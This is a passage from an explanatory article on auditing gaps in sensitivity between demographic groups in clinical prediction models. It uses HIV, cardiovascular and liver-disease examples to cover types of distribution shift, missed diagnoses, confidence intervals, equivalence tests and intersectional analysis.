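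The older equation, PCE, had an AUC of 0.81, with no detectable difference between the sexes. But its median estimate of ten-year cardiovascular risk was 5.5% for men and 1.6% for women, and the conventional threshold is 7.5%. That threshold caught 75% of the affected men and 29% of the affected women. (Both equations predict events such as heart attacks, not calcium, so the study is a test of ranking and thresholds rather than calibration.)

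Results for the newer equation, PREVENT, show how much the gap depends on the threshold:

| PREVENT threshold | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 32% | 14% | 19 |
| 3.7% for men, 4.9% for women | 71% | 33% | 38 |
| 2.7% | 83% | 66% | 16 |

The gap in sensitivity between men and women is almost as small at a threshold of 7.5% as at 2.7%, but only because the higher threshold misses most affected people of both sexes. At 2.7%, it takes 3.7 scans to find one affected man and 9.4 to find one affected woman.

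Image-analysis models can also show gaps in sensitivity without gaps in ranking. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers searched for patient subgroups poorly served by a model that detects enlarged hearts on X-rays. Sensitivity differed significantly in 6 of 17 subgroups, but only one AUC difference in all the experiments was significant.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

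Pfohl and colleagues classify differences between groups by whether the predictors help cause the outcome, as smoking helps cause lung cancer, or result from it, as abnormal blood tests result from a failing liver. Each setting has two basic kinds of difference, and real groups often differ in a combination of these ways.

| Type of difference | What is the same in both groups | What differs | Example |
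|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The risk that goes with a given record | How common each kind of record is | One group smokes more |
| Outcome shift | How common each kind of record is | The risk that goes with a given record | Partners' HIV risk differs but is not on record |
| Label shift | What cases and non-cases look like | The base rate | A disease is rarer in one group but causes the same test results |
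| Presentation shift | The base rate | What cases and non-cases look like | A disease causes milder test results in one group |

The best possible predictor gives each patient the true proportion of cases among people with the same record and group membership. None of the four settings guarantees that this predictor has equal sensitivity across groups. Pfohl and colleagues identify only one exception, which is a model that ignores group membership under label shift. Even a bad model of this kind has equal sensitivity, because the records of cases have the same distribution in both groups.

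The invented example is almost exactly a label shift. In both sexes, about half of the cases and 2% of the non-cases have the higher-risk kind of record. Suppose these records look the same for men and women, and the developers leave sex out of the model. The 2,000 higher-risk men and 2,000 higher-risk women then form one group of 4,000 with 24 expected cases, so the model gives each of them a risk of 0.6%. All of them are now above the 0.5% threshold, and sensitivity is 50.5% for both sexes.

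However, the model now predicts three times these women's true risk and understates the men's by 40%. Adding sex as a predictor corrects both errors, but sensitivity among women drops from 50.5% to zero. A more accurate model can therefore have a larger gap in sensitivity. In simulations, Pfohl and colleagues found that including group membership generally improved predictions and net benefit when it carried extra information about risk, but often raised sensitivity while lowering specificity, or the reverse.

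Weighted evaluation is a proposed way to check whether a known difference between groups explains a gap in sensitivity. Suppose that the women in a dataset are younger than the men, and that the model does worse for young people. An auditor weights each patient in the whole population by the probability that someone of that age is a woman, which gives the weighted population the same age distribution as the women. If the model's sensitivity in the weighted population matches its sensitivity in women, age can account for the gap. If its sensitivity in women is still lower, something else must be contributing.

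An auditor can control for all the predictors in the same way, or for the score itself. Controlling for the score tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Controlling for the predictors should explain a gap under covariate shift, but generally not under outcome or presentation shift.

A model can pass this test and still perform badly. If it ignores sex and handles young people badly, it will pass when the auditor controls for age, because it fails young men and young women alike. The test also needs groups that overlap. In the invented example, no man has the same score as any woman, so weighting the population by score leaves only the women, and the test compares them with themselves.

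### Predictors that work better for one group

A predictor can predict the outcome well in one group and barely at all in another. MSM status in the HIV models is an extreme case. To check for this, evaluators can calculate the AUC within each group, then refit the model on only the group with the lower AUC to see whether other predictors become important.

A model can have the same absolute calibration error in two groups even when its errors run in opposite directions. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a clinical signal is more reliable in one group than in another. The published error figures imply that the signal is right 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. A model that assigns 75% confidence to the signal everywhere is underconfident by 15 percentage points in the first group and overconfident by 15 points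 in the second. An auditor has to check the direction of the errors, as well as their size, to see this difference.

Compared with HIV, liver disease can differ less between the sexes in base rate and more in how it appears in blood tests. Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, rebuilt four kinds of model on a widely used dataset of 583 patients from India. In this dataset, 65% of the women and 73% of the men had the disease, yet sensitivity was 3 to 24 percentage points lower for women, depending on the model. The enzymes ALT and AST ranked higher as predictors among women, and the protein albumin did among men.

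Straw and Wu also report lower AUCs for women in three of the four models, but these figures cannot show how well the models rank women, because they were almost certainly calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. An AUC calculated that way is the average of sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold, and the reported AUC gaps match the gaps in that average for all four models. In the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, women's sensitivity was 21.0 points lower and their specificity 7.4 points higher. Half of the difference between those numbers is 6.8, the reported AUC gap.

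All four models also had lower false positive rates for women, by 7 to 18 points. A group with both lower sensitivity and a lower false positive rate usually has lower scores overall, so part of the sensitivity gap is probably a threshold effect here too. This is especially likely for logistic regression, where women's sensitivity was 24 points lower and their false positive rate 18 points lower.

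Newer work gives better evidence that a model can be worse at identifying affected women than affected men. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* (Jamalinia, Targher and colleagues, 2026) reports separate models for men and women, trained at an Iranian heart hospital to detect fatty liver disease. At cut-offs that kept specificity above 90%, the men's model detected 76% of affected men (95% confidence interval 62% to 89%), and the women's model detected 36% of affected women (23% to 51%). The AUCs were 0.79 for men and 0.68 for women, though these too are close to the average of sensitivity and specificity at one cut-off.

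The training data included 185 women and 127 men, so a shortage of women cannot explain this result. Time spent sitting was the top-ranked predictor for men, while waist circumference and body mass index were the most informative for women. Jamalinia and colleagues suspect that the women's model lacked important information that the hospital had not collected, such as number of pregnancies and use of hormone therapy. The sensitivities are probably somewhat too high, because the test groups were small (55 men and 79 women) and the team chose the cut-offs using the same patients.

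### Too few cases, or too little about each patient

A model trained on few cases from a group may learn that group's patterns badly or mistake noise for a pattern. One check is to retrain the model with increasing numbers of cases from the group. If the group's AUC in new patients is still rising once all the available cases are used, more data should help. If it has levelled off, the predictors are probably limiting performance.

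Balancing the dataset is a poor substitute for this check. Straw and Wu retrained their models on equal numbers of women and men, using software that creates artificial patients by blending real patients' data.

| Model | Sensitivity gap, original data | Sensitivity gap, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21 points | 13 points |
| Logistic regression | 24 points | 29 points |
| Naive Bayes | 19 points | 20 points |
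| Support vector machine | 3 points | 5 points in women's favour |

The balancing changed the base rates, which makes the mixed results less surprising. The new dataset had 408 healthy women and 187 women with liver disease, so the disease rate among women had fallen from 65% to 31%, compared with 54% among men. Training a model on these data tends to lower women's scores because most of the women in them are healthy. The software also added no information about real women beyond what came from the original 142.

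Training a model on only one group can make its predictions worse. In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of liver cancer, a model trained only on men had an AUC of 0.927 in men and 0.834 in women. A model trained only on women also did worse in men than in women. Training on both sexes gave the best results, which suggests that much of what a model learns from men helps it rank women by risk.

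The size of a group doesn't reliably predict how well a model performs for it. In the intensive care data that Roller and colleagues studied, Black patients were 9% of the population, Hispanic patients 3% and Asian patients 2%. Yet the AUC was lowest for Black patients, at 0.86, compared with 0.97 for Hispanic patients and 0.91 for Asian patients, though the figures for the two smaller groups are imprecise. Another intensive care study, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), recommends choosing extra training data by outcome rate instead of demographics. The new data should bring the model's average prediction closer to the subgroup's actual outcome rate.

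A group can also include many patients but have little information recorded about each one. Roller and colleagues tested a model that sorts German emergency patients by urgency. Sensitivity for the most urgent category was 86% overall but 67% among patients with no recorded age. The missing age may not itself explain the lower sensitivity, because ambulance crews may skip it in chaotic situations where other details are missing too. To check whether sparse records contribute, an auditor can count visits, tests and blank fields in each group, then compare sensitivity between groups among patients with similarly complete records.

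### Cases that nobody diagnosed

Every check so far assumes that the data correctly identify who developed the condition, but a patient whom nobody tests counts as healthy. Suppose that 20 women have kidney disease, doctors diagnose 10 of them, and a model flagged 8 of those 10 and 2 of the others. An audit would report a sensitivity of 80%, when the true figure is 50%. The two undiagnosed women whom the model flagged would also count as false alarms.

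*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 123,460 people in Britain. Women's odds of having a urine test for kidney disease in any six-month period were 0.69 times men's, after adjustment for age and other conditions. Diabetes multiplied the odds of having the test by about ten.

The team's correction treats kidney disease as a hidden process with three stages: none, early and late. In each six-month period, a person may move to a later stage and may be tested. The method uses the test results and the stage at diagnosis to estimate how fast the disease progresses and how often each group is tested. It then fills in the cases that doctors would probably have found if everyone had been tested at the same rate as a chosen reference group, and the team trains a new model on the completed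 data.

Against these filled-in outcomes, a standard model underestimated risk in people without diabetes, with 1.55 cases for every one it predicted. Removing sex, ethnicity and deprivation from the predictors left the ratio at 1.55. The new model lowered it to 1.01, which shows that the model learned the filled-in outcomes but not that those outcomes were right. Simulations give a fairer test because the true outcomes are known. In them, the method reduced the ratio for the under-tested group from 1.34 to about 1 when its assumptions held, but only from 1.33 to 1.20 when the diagnostic test missed some cases.

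Missed diagnoses in one group do more damage to a model's predictions for that group when the model can tell the groups apart. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers labelled a quarter of one group's cases as healthy and trained models on medical images. Performance did not fall significantly where group membership was hard to detect from the image, because the models learned what the disease looks like from the other group. The models generally did worse on the mislabelled group where membership was easy to detect. A model that has sex as a predictor can always separate men from women, so the second result is the one to expect with health records.

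Setting the threshold using faulty labels from one group can lower sensitivity in every group. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with mammograms. When the model could not distinguish the groups, errors in one group's training labels barely changed sensitivity if the researchers set the threshold using correct labels. When they used the faulty labels instead, sensitivity fell from about 92% to 83% in every group.

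An auditor can look for missed diagnoses by comparing how often patients with similar risk are tested in each group, and how advanced their disease is at diagnosis. If one group's disease is more often advanced at diagnosis, that group has probably been tested too little.

### Who gets into the data

Selection can distort risks in a similar way. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, 80% of people without the outcome enter the dataset, but only 50% of cases in one group and 25% of cases in the other. People whose true risk is 1% then appear to have a risk of 0.63% in the first group and 0.31% in the second. A model trained on these data with a threshold of 0.5% would flag these people only in the first group, and a calibration check on the same data would not reveal the distortion.

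Selection into the data does less harm when it depends only on group membership or on predictors that the model uses. The best possible model for each group then still gives correct risks in the full population, although sensitivity may change. Researchers need outside information, such as a disease registry or a population survey, to find out how people entered the data. In the Iranian study, 64% of patients had fatty liver disease, about twice the proportion in the general population, because doctors had referred them all for heart scans.

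### An order of diagnosis

An auditor who finds a sensitivity gap can start by comparing the AUC within each group, calculated from the scores themselves. If the AUCs are about equal, the model ranks patients similarly well within both groups, and the gap probably comes from the threshold or the level of the scores. The women-only HIV model that doubled sensitivity without raising AUC fits this pattern. A lower AUC in one group suggests weak predictors, too few training cases or thin records. It can also mean that patients in that group are more alike and therefore harder to rank, which weighted evaluation can help to test.

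The next step is to check calibration within each group, especially near the threshold. Neher and Wolfson found different subgroups when they searched cardiac risk models by calibration, sensitivity or precision, so a good result on one measure does not remove the need to check the others.

| AUC in the group with low sensitivity | Calibration in that group | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As high as in other groups | Good | A lower base rate |
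| As high as in other groups | Predicted risks too low | The model leaves out something that raises the group's risk, or the training data undercounted its cases |
| Lower | Good | Weak predictors or thin records |
| Lower | Poor | Too few training cases, or predictors that work differently in this group |

The third step is to plot the scores of the cases in each group, which shows how many are just below the threshold and how many are far below it. In the Brazilian study, 29 of the 89 affected women scored at least 4.9% on PREVENT. Another 30 scored between 2.7% and 4.9%, and 24 more scored between 1.6% and 2.7%. Lowering the threshold to 1.6% would find 83 of the 89, but nearly half of all the women would need a scan. If the missed cases have the same scores as healthy people, no threshold can separate the two groups.

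The last step is to check blank fields, testing rates, stage at diagnosis and routes into the dataset. This is worth doing even if the other results look good, because the AUC, the calibration check and the plot all depend on recorded outcomes. If doctors test one group less, all three reflect only the cases doctors found.

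## How large is a measured gap, and how certain is it?

A sensitivity gap needs an explanation only if it reflects more than chance. An audit measures sensitivity in one sample of patients, and a sample from other years would give different figures. Audits often don't report this uncertainty. cancer.fr (2026) summarises a *Lancet Digital Health* review of fairness metrics for clinical AI, which found shortcomings in how these metrics quantify uncertainty.

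Studies usually express uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. In the Kaiser Permanente validation, the 14 women were all the female cases on record, so the uncertainty is about how well the model would perform on similar women in the future.

### Count the cases, not the patients

Sensitivity is the share of cases that a model identifies, so its precision depends on the number of cases. The Kaiser validation included 606,701 members, but its sensitivity for women is based on only the 14 who acquired HIV. Including more women who did not acquire HIV would not make that estimate more precise.

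A large group can still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the test data included 908 X-rays of patients with a lung lesion. The model's accuracy in this group was 92%, plus or minus 2 percentage points. Its sensitivity was 44%, plus or minus 11 points, which is roughly the margin expected from 80 cases.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of methods for making early warning systems fairer, includes a group of 42 people of unknown gender. Sensitivity in this group was 67% (interval 44% to 88%), and one of the methods raised it to 72%. The published rates imply that the group had 18 cases, so the method found 13 cases instead of 12. It also raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 10.

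### The HIV figures with their uncertainty

Most textbooks give the 95% interval for a proportion as

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed proportion and n is the number of cases. For the 32 of 69 men whom the Kaiser model found, this gives 46.4% ± 11.8 points, which is reasonable. For the women, p̂ is 0, so the square root is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. According to the formula, 14 missed women prove that the model will never find any woman.

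The formula fails because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed proportion, as if it were the true proportion. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, also fails here, because all 14 women were missed and every resample therefore gives a sensitivity of zero.

The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true sensitivities p are compatible with the data. It keeps every p for which the observed proportion is within 1.96 standard errors, and calculates the standard error from p itself:

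|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When p̂ is 0, the upper limit of the Wilson interval simplifies to 1.96²/(n + 1.96²). For the 14 women, this is 3.84/17.84, or about 22%. For men, the interval is 35% to 58%.

An exact calculation gives nearly the same answer for women. If the model's true sensitivity is p, the chance that it misses all 14 is (1 − p)^14, which falls to 2.5% when p is 23%. With a true sensitivity of 10%, the model would miss all 14 almost a quarter of the time. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) suggests another fix, the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data before applying the textbook method. This would turn 0 of 14 into 2 of 18 and put the upper limit a little above 25%.

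The gap between the sexes is 46.4 points. Newcombe's method calculates an interval for this gap from the two Wilson intervals. The lower limit depends on the distance from the men's estimate down to their lower limit (11.3 points) and the distance from the women's estimate up to their upper limit (21.5 points). These combine as √(11.3² + 21.5²) = 24.3, so the lower limit for the gap is 46.4 − 24.3, or about 22 points. The upper limit, calculated similarly from the men's upper limit and the women's lower limit, is 58 points.

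The textbook method would give an interval of 35 to 58 points for the gap, because it treats the women's result as certain. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a software guide from PSI AIMS, recommends against using that method for differences. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015) found that Newcombe's intervals were comparable in accuracy and width to those from the Miettinen–Nurminen method, another common choice.

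More data on men would do little to make the estimate of the gap more precise. Even if the team had known that the men's true sensitivity was exactly 46.4%, the lower limit for the gap would have risen only from 22 to 25 percentage points.

Fisher's exact test checks whether chance alone could explain the gap. The model flagged 32 of the 83 cases and missed 51. If its flags had nothing to do with sex, the probability that all 14 women would land among the 51 missed cases is

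(51/83) × (50/82) × … × (38/70) ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. (This is a one-sided p-value, since it counts only results that are bad for women.) The gap is real. Its size is much less certain, and the data are compatible with a model that finds one woman in five.

### How many cases would be enough?

Rearranging the textbook formula gives the number of cases needed to estimate sensitivity to within ±d:

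n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

For a sensitivity near 50% and a margin of ±10 points, n is 3.84 × 0.25/0.01, or 96 cases, about seven times as many as the 14 women. Dividing n by the base rate gives the number of patients needed. The last column of this table uses the rate in the Kaiser validation, roughly one case per 21,000 women.

| Cases | 95% interval if the model finds half | Upper limit if it finds none | Women needed at Kaiser's rate |
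|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27% to 73% | 22% | 300,000 |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 7% | 1.1 million |
| 96 | 40% to 60% | 4% | 2.1 million |
| 384 | 45% to 55% | 1% | 8.2 million |

Whittle and colleagues suggest aiming for an interval no more than 10 points wide, as in the last row. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

These numbers are for one group. Estimating the gap between two groups to within ±10 points takes about 192 cases in each, because both estimates contribute error. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan significance tests for groups of unequal size.

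The formula gives too few cases when sensitivity is close to 100%. For a COVID-19 model with an expected sensitivity of 98.8%, Whittle and colleagues calculate that 19 cases would give an interval 10 points wide. But if the model found all 19, the Wilson interval would run from 83% to 100%. Whittle and colleagues expect that measuring calibration will usually require a larger sample anyway. For the same model, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that 949 patients are needed, including 408 cases, mainly to measure calibration.

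An older rule of thumb is to have at least 100 cases and 100 non-cases. Riley and colleagues consider this a starting point at best, since precision also depends on the model and the setting. The Kaiser validation had only 83 cases, so it does not meet this minimum even with both sexes combined.

### Points, ratios or people

The same gap can look small or large depending on which measure the auditor reports. If a model finds 95% of cases in one group and 90% in another, the sensitivities differ by 5 percentage points and their ratio is only 1.06. But the model misses 5% of cases in the first group and 10% in the second, so its false negative rate is twice as high in the second group.

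When an auditor compares a ratio with a fixed limit, the result can depend on whether the ratio uses sensitivities or false negative rates. Many fairness studies use the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is a possible reason to investigate. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cancer model with a sensitivity of 75% in a disadvantaged group and 90% in a privileged one. The ratio of sensitivities is 0.83, which passes, but the ratio of false negative rates is 2.5, twice the corresponding upper limit of 1.25.

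| Kaiser validation | Men | Women | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 46% | 0% | 46 points; ratio 0 |
| False negative rate | 54% | 100% | 46 points; ratio 1.9 |
| Cases missed | 37 | 14 | 73% of missed cases are men |

The ratio of sensitivities doesn't show how large the gap is here. With women's sensitivity in the numerator, it is 0 whether the model found 1% of the men's cases or all of them, and with men's in the numerator it is undefined. The difference is 46 percentage points in both rows, apart from its sign, so switching between cases found and cases missed can't make the gap look smaller.

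The model missed 37 men and 14 women who acquired HIV, so a health system that wanted to prevent as many infections as possible might still start with the missed men, even though the model's sensitivity was lower for women. Raising women's sensitivity to the men's level would have found only about six or seven more women, but a woman who will acquire HIV would have gone from no chance of being flagged to a nearly even chance. Readers can work out the other measures from the difference in percentage points, its interval and the underlying counts.

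### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that two groups have the same sensitivity. If p is below 0.05, the auditor calls the gap significant. Otherwise, the data might show that the gap is small, or there might be too few cases to tell. *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists by Halsey (2025), explains that an ordinary p-value can only count against the assumption of no difference, never for it.

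Some fairness studies make this mistake. *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, a study of eligibility for lung cancer screening, tested whether sensitivity differed between Black and White participants. It counted eligibility as fair if p was 0.05 or higher, although it also reported how large the differences were. Under such a rule, a model with a real gap in sensitivity is more likely to pass if it is tested on very few people.

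A group can be too small for any gap to be statistically significant. Suppose the men's sensitivity is known to be 46% and there are five female cases. Even if the model missed all five, the gap would not be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, because a model with 46% sensitivity for women would miss all five by chance more than 2.5% of the time. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this the "no-power" zone. Their example concerns decisions rather than sensitivity. If a system turns down 90% of people overall, a test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are turned down.

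With very large datasets, by contrast, a significance test will flag any gap, even one too small to matter, as Huang and Hooker (2026) point out in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. The benchmark in *KAISEN* contains both large gaps that are not significant and small gaps that are. Across 15 patient attributes, the size of the gap predicted only loosely how often it was significant (a rank correlation of 0.56).

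An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable, and then assumes that the true gap is at least that big until the data show otherwise. In practice, this means calculating a 90% confidence interval and checking whether all of it lies within the margin. (The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, at 5% each.) Here are four examples with a margin of ±10 points:

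| Cases found, first group | Cases found, second group | Gap | Significant? | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 of 4,000 | 2,880 of 4,000 | 3 | Yes | 1 to 5 | Equivalent |
| 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 0 | No | −16 to 16 | Inconclusive |
| 30 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 15 | No | −2 to 31 | Inconclusive |
| 32 of 69 (Kaiser men) | 0 of 14 (Kaiser women) | 46 | Yes | 28 to 56 | Different |

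In the first example, the gap is statistically significant even though the auditor has already decided that it is tolerable. In the second, the groups have identical results, but the auditor still can't conclude that they are equivalent.

In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) used this approach on their own company's software, which helps insurers decide whether to approve treatments. They set a margin of ±5 points and used slightly stricter 95% intervals. Most comparisons fell within the margin, but the comparison of White and non-White patients was inconclusive because too few records stated the patient's race. A significance test alone might have led them to report no racial difference. However, they compared overall error rates, which combine wrongful approvals with unnecessary referrals to a human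 reviewer and so could hide a gap in one of them.

Choosing the margin is the hard part. Watson and colleagues use the four-fifths rule so that their results can be compared with other work, but they warn against adopting it without thought. If a model detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group, the rule would allow it to detect only 76 of 100 in another, and they doubt that any clinician would accept 19 more missed cancers. They suggest asking clinicians how many extra missed cases per hundred would be tolerable. If the answer is five, sensitivity in the second group must be at least 90%, which gives a ratio of about 0.95. The auditor should set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards one can always find a margin that the model passes.

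Equivalence tests also need a lot of data. Watson and colleagues calculated how many patients a study would need for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if a model performed equally well in both groups. In their standard scenario, a quarter of patients have the condition, a quarter belong to the disadvantaged group, and sensitivity is 75%.

| What the auditor compares, with limits of 0.80 and 1.25 | Patients needed |
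|---|---|
| Ratio of sensitivities | 1,230 |
| Ratio of false negative rates | 11,067 |
| Odds ratio | 19,672 |

The first test needs relatively few patients because it is lenient. If the privileged group's sensitivity is 75%, the limits allow a sensitivity of 60% to 94% in the other group. Applying the same limits to the false negative rate would allow a sensitivity of only 69% to 80%. With a base rate of 1%, even the lenient test would need about 30,700 patients.

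A single health system could not meet this requirement for HIV. Showing that sensitivities near 50% are within 10 points of each other, with the same 80% chance of success, would take about 430 cases of each sex. At Kaiser's rate, that means following about nine million women. A developer could fairly object that no model would ever pass. However, an inconclusive result means only that we don't yet know whether the model is unfair, which is also true when a test on the same data finds no significant difference.

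Some audits skip statistical tests and fail any model whose gap exceeds a cut-off. Ferrara and colleagues call this brittle because it applies the same cut-off to a group of 10 as to a group of 10,000. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) found that even the way a computer rounds its numbers can change the verdict. When the researchers ran the same models under different numerical settings, the verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the gap's confidence interval included the cut-off, and in none of the other 43.

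### One threshold or all of them

Sampling error is often smaller than the effect of moving the threshold. In *Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction*, the two cut-offs for the women's model gave sensitivities 41 percentage points apart. The 30% of the data set aside for testing would have included about 437 cases, enough to keep sampling error under 5 percentage points either way.

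An auditor can plot each group's sensitivity at every threshold. The published Kaiser result is a single point on such a plot, so it doesn't show whether the 14 women had predicted risks just below the threshold or close to zero. With 14 cases, the women's curve would rise in steps of about 7 percentage points, so its exact shape would mean little, but it would show roughly where the steps were.

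The false positive rate belongs on the same plot. Van Calster and colleagues call sensitivity an "improper" measure because a model with wrong probabilities can score better on it than one with the right probabilities. For example, doubling every predicted risk can raise sensitivity but never lower it.

A curve also gives an auditor many thresholds at which to find a large gap, so the widest gap on it will usually be partly due to chance. Ordinary 95% intervals do not account for this search, because each applies to a single threshold. It is safer to test the gap at the threshold the clinic uses, then check the curve to see how much the gap changes at other thresholds.

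### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Sensitivity comes out too high when an auditor measures it on the same patients used to choose the threshold. Suppose an auditor lowers the threshold for women until it catches 8 of 10 female cases, and reports a sensitivity of 80%. The threshold then equals the eighth-highest score among those cases. The next female case is equally likely to score in any of the 11 intervals above, between and below the ten scores, and 8 of those intervals are above the threshold. The expected sensitivity in new patients is therefore 8/11, or about 73%.

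The error shrinks as the number of cases grows. If the auditor does the same for men and catches 80 of 100, the expected sensitivity is 80/101, or 79%. The audit would report equal sensitivity at the two thresholds, even though the expected sensitivity is six points lower for the smaller group.

Choosing the threshold in advance or on separate data avoids the problem. If neither is possible, the auditor can bootstrap the whole procedure, choosing a new threshold in each resample and measuring its sensitivity on the patients left out. *Fairness Theatre* keeps each method's settings fixed when computing its intervals, so they include uncertainty from the evaluation but not from earlier choices.

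### Repeated visits and unfinished follow-up

The formulas above assume that every case is a different person, but hospital data often count visits. In a diabetes dataset that *Same Model, Different People* examined, the sensitivities for two racial groups were based on 43 and 31 visits that ended in readmission, from only 38 and 24 patients. A model tends to give the same patient similar scores at each visit. If it always classified all of a patient's visits the same way, the 31 visits would contain no more information than 24 separate patients, and the interval should be at least 14% wider. The simplest correction is to bootstrap patients rather than visits, so that all of a person's visits enter or leave a resample together.

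Incomplete follow-up is a problem for any model that predicts future events. The Kaiser model predicts diagnoses up to three years ahead, but the paper came out in 2019, so the team could not have followed anyone who entered the study in 2017 for the full period. Some people counted as non-cases may have received a diagnosis later, or elsewhere after leaving Kaiser.

Like undiagnosed cases, these missing cases bias sensitivity if the model flagged them at a different rate from the cases on record. This could easily happen, because a model that relies on recent tests and prescriptions may be better at predicting diagnoses in the next few months than in the third year. Short follow-up would then make the model's sensitivity look higher than it is, and if women leave a health plan at different times from men, the measured gap between them would be wrong too.

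Survival analysis can correct for some of the error caused by incomplete follow-up. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the proportion of a group that will be diagnosed by a given time, using each person's data for as long as they remain under observation. An auditor can apply it separately to flagged and unflagged women. If 1,000 flagged women have an estimated three-year risk of 1%, and 100,000 unflagged women have one of 0.02%, the expected numbers of cases are 10 and 20, and sensitivity is 10/30, or 33%.

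Whittle and colleagues use a related method, which gives each person a "pseudo-observation" in place of a yes-or-no outcome. To calculate a person's pseudo-observation, the auditor multiplies the estimated risk in the whole group by the number of people, N, then estimates the risk again without that person and subtracts N − 1 times the new estimate. Both methods assume that people who leave have the same risk as similar people who stay. Whittle and colleagues suggest calculating pseudo-observations separately within bands of predicted risk, so that the assumption only has to hold among people with similar predicted risks.

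## What do combined categories show, and how much of it is noise?

Combining attributes such as race and sex can reveal gaps in sensitivity that are hidden when each attribute is examined alone. But it also divides the same cases among more groups, so each estimate is less certain and chance can produce larger gaps.

### Gaps that cancel out

Suppose an auditor finds these results for a model, with 100 cases in each combined group:

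| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90 found | 50 found | 70% |
| Black | 50 found | 90 found | 70% |
| Both races | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Separate audits by sex and by race would find no gap, although the model misses half of the White women and half of the Black men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Their example is a system that selects every Black man, every White woman and nobody else, and so selects half of each sex and half of each race.

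Differences between groups are unlikely to cancel exactly in practice, but an average can hide low sensitivity in a small group even when they don't. If women are 30% of the Black cases, a model can have a sensitivity of 70% for Black patients overall while missing every case among Black women. If women are half of the Black cases and overall sensitivity is still 70%, sensitivity for Black women must be at least 40%.

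To see how much the combination of race and sex matters, an auditor can compare the gap in sensitivity between men and women across racial groups. In the table, sensitivity is 40 points higher for men than for women among White patients and 40 points lower among Black patients. Statisticians call the 80-point difference between these gaps an interaction. With four groups of equal size, its standard error is twice that of the overall gap between men and women, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many cases.

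The Kaiser Permanente HIV model would have passed an audit by race, but its sensitivity was zero for women of every race in the data. An audit by sex alone would have caught this failure, and splitting the 14 female cases by race would only have weakened the evidence. If the model misses all four female cases in a group, the 95% interval for its sensitivity in that group extends to 49%, compared with 22% for all 14 together.

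### Chest X-rays and doubtful labels

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is an early and influential study of combined groups in medicine. The team trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, with about 700,000 images in total. The models predicted labels including "no finding", which means that the X-ray shows no disease. The team called a patient underdiagnosed if the model predicted "no finding" for an X-ray labelled as showing disease, so the underdiagnosis rate is one minus the sensitivity for disease of any kind.

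In the largest collection, from Boston, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes. Some combinations of these groups had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among people under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The team left out groups with 15 or fewer members. In a collection from the National Institutes of Health, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and people over 80.

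Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, meaning the model called fewer of their healthy patients ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that simple noise could not explain this pattern, because it would increase both kinds of error.

A published reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022), pointed out that a single threshold produces the same pattern when disease is more common in some groups than in others. In the Stanford collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. A model that learns this difference will classify more young women as healthy, including some who are ill.

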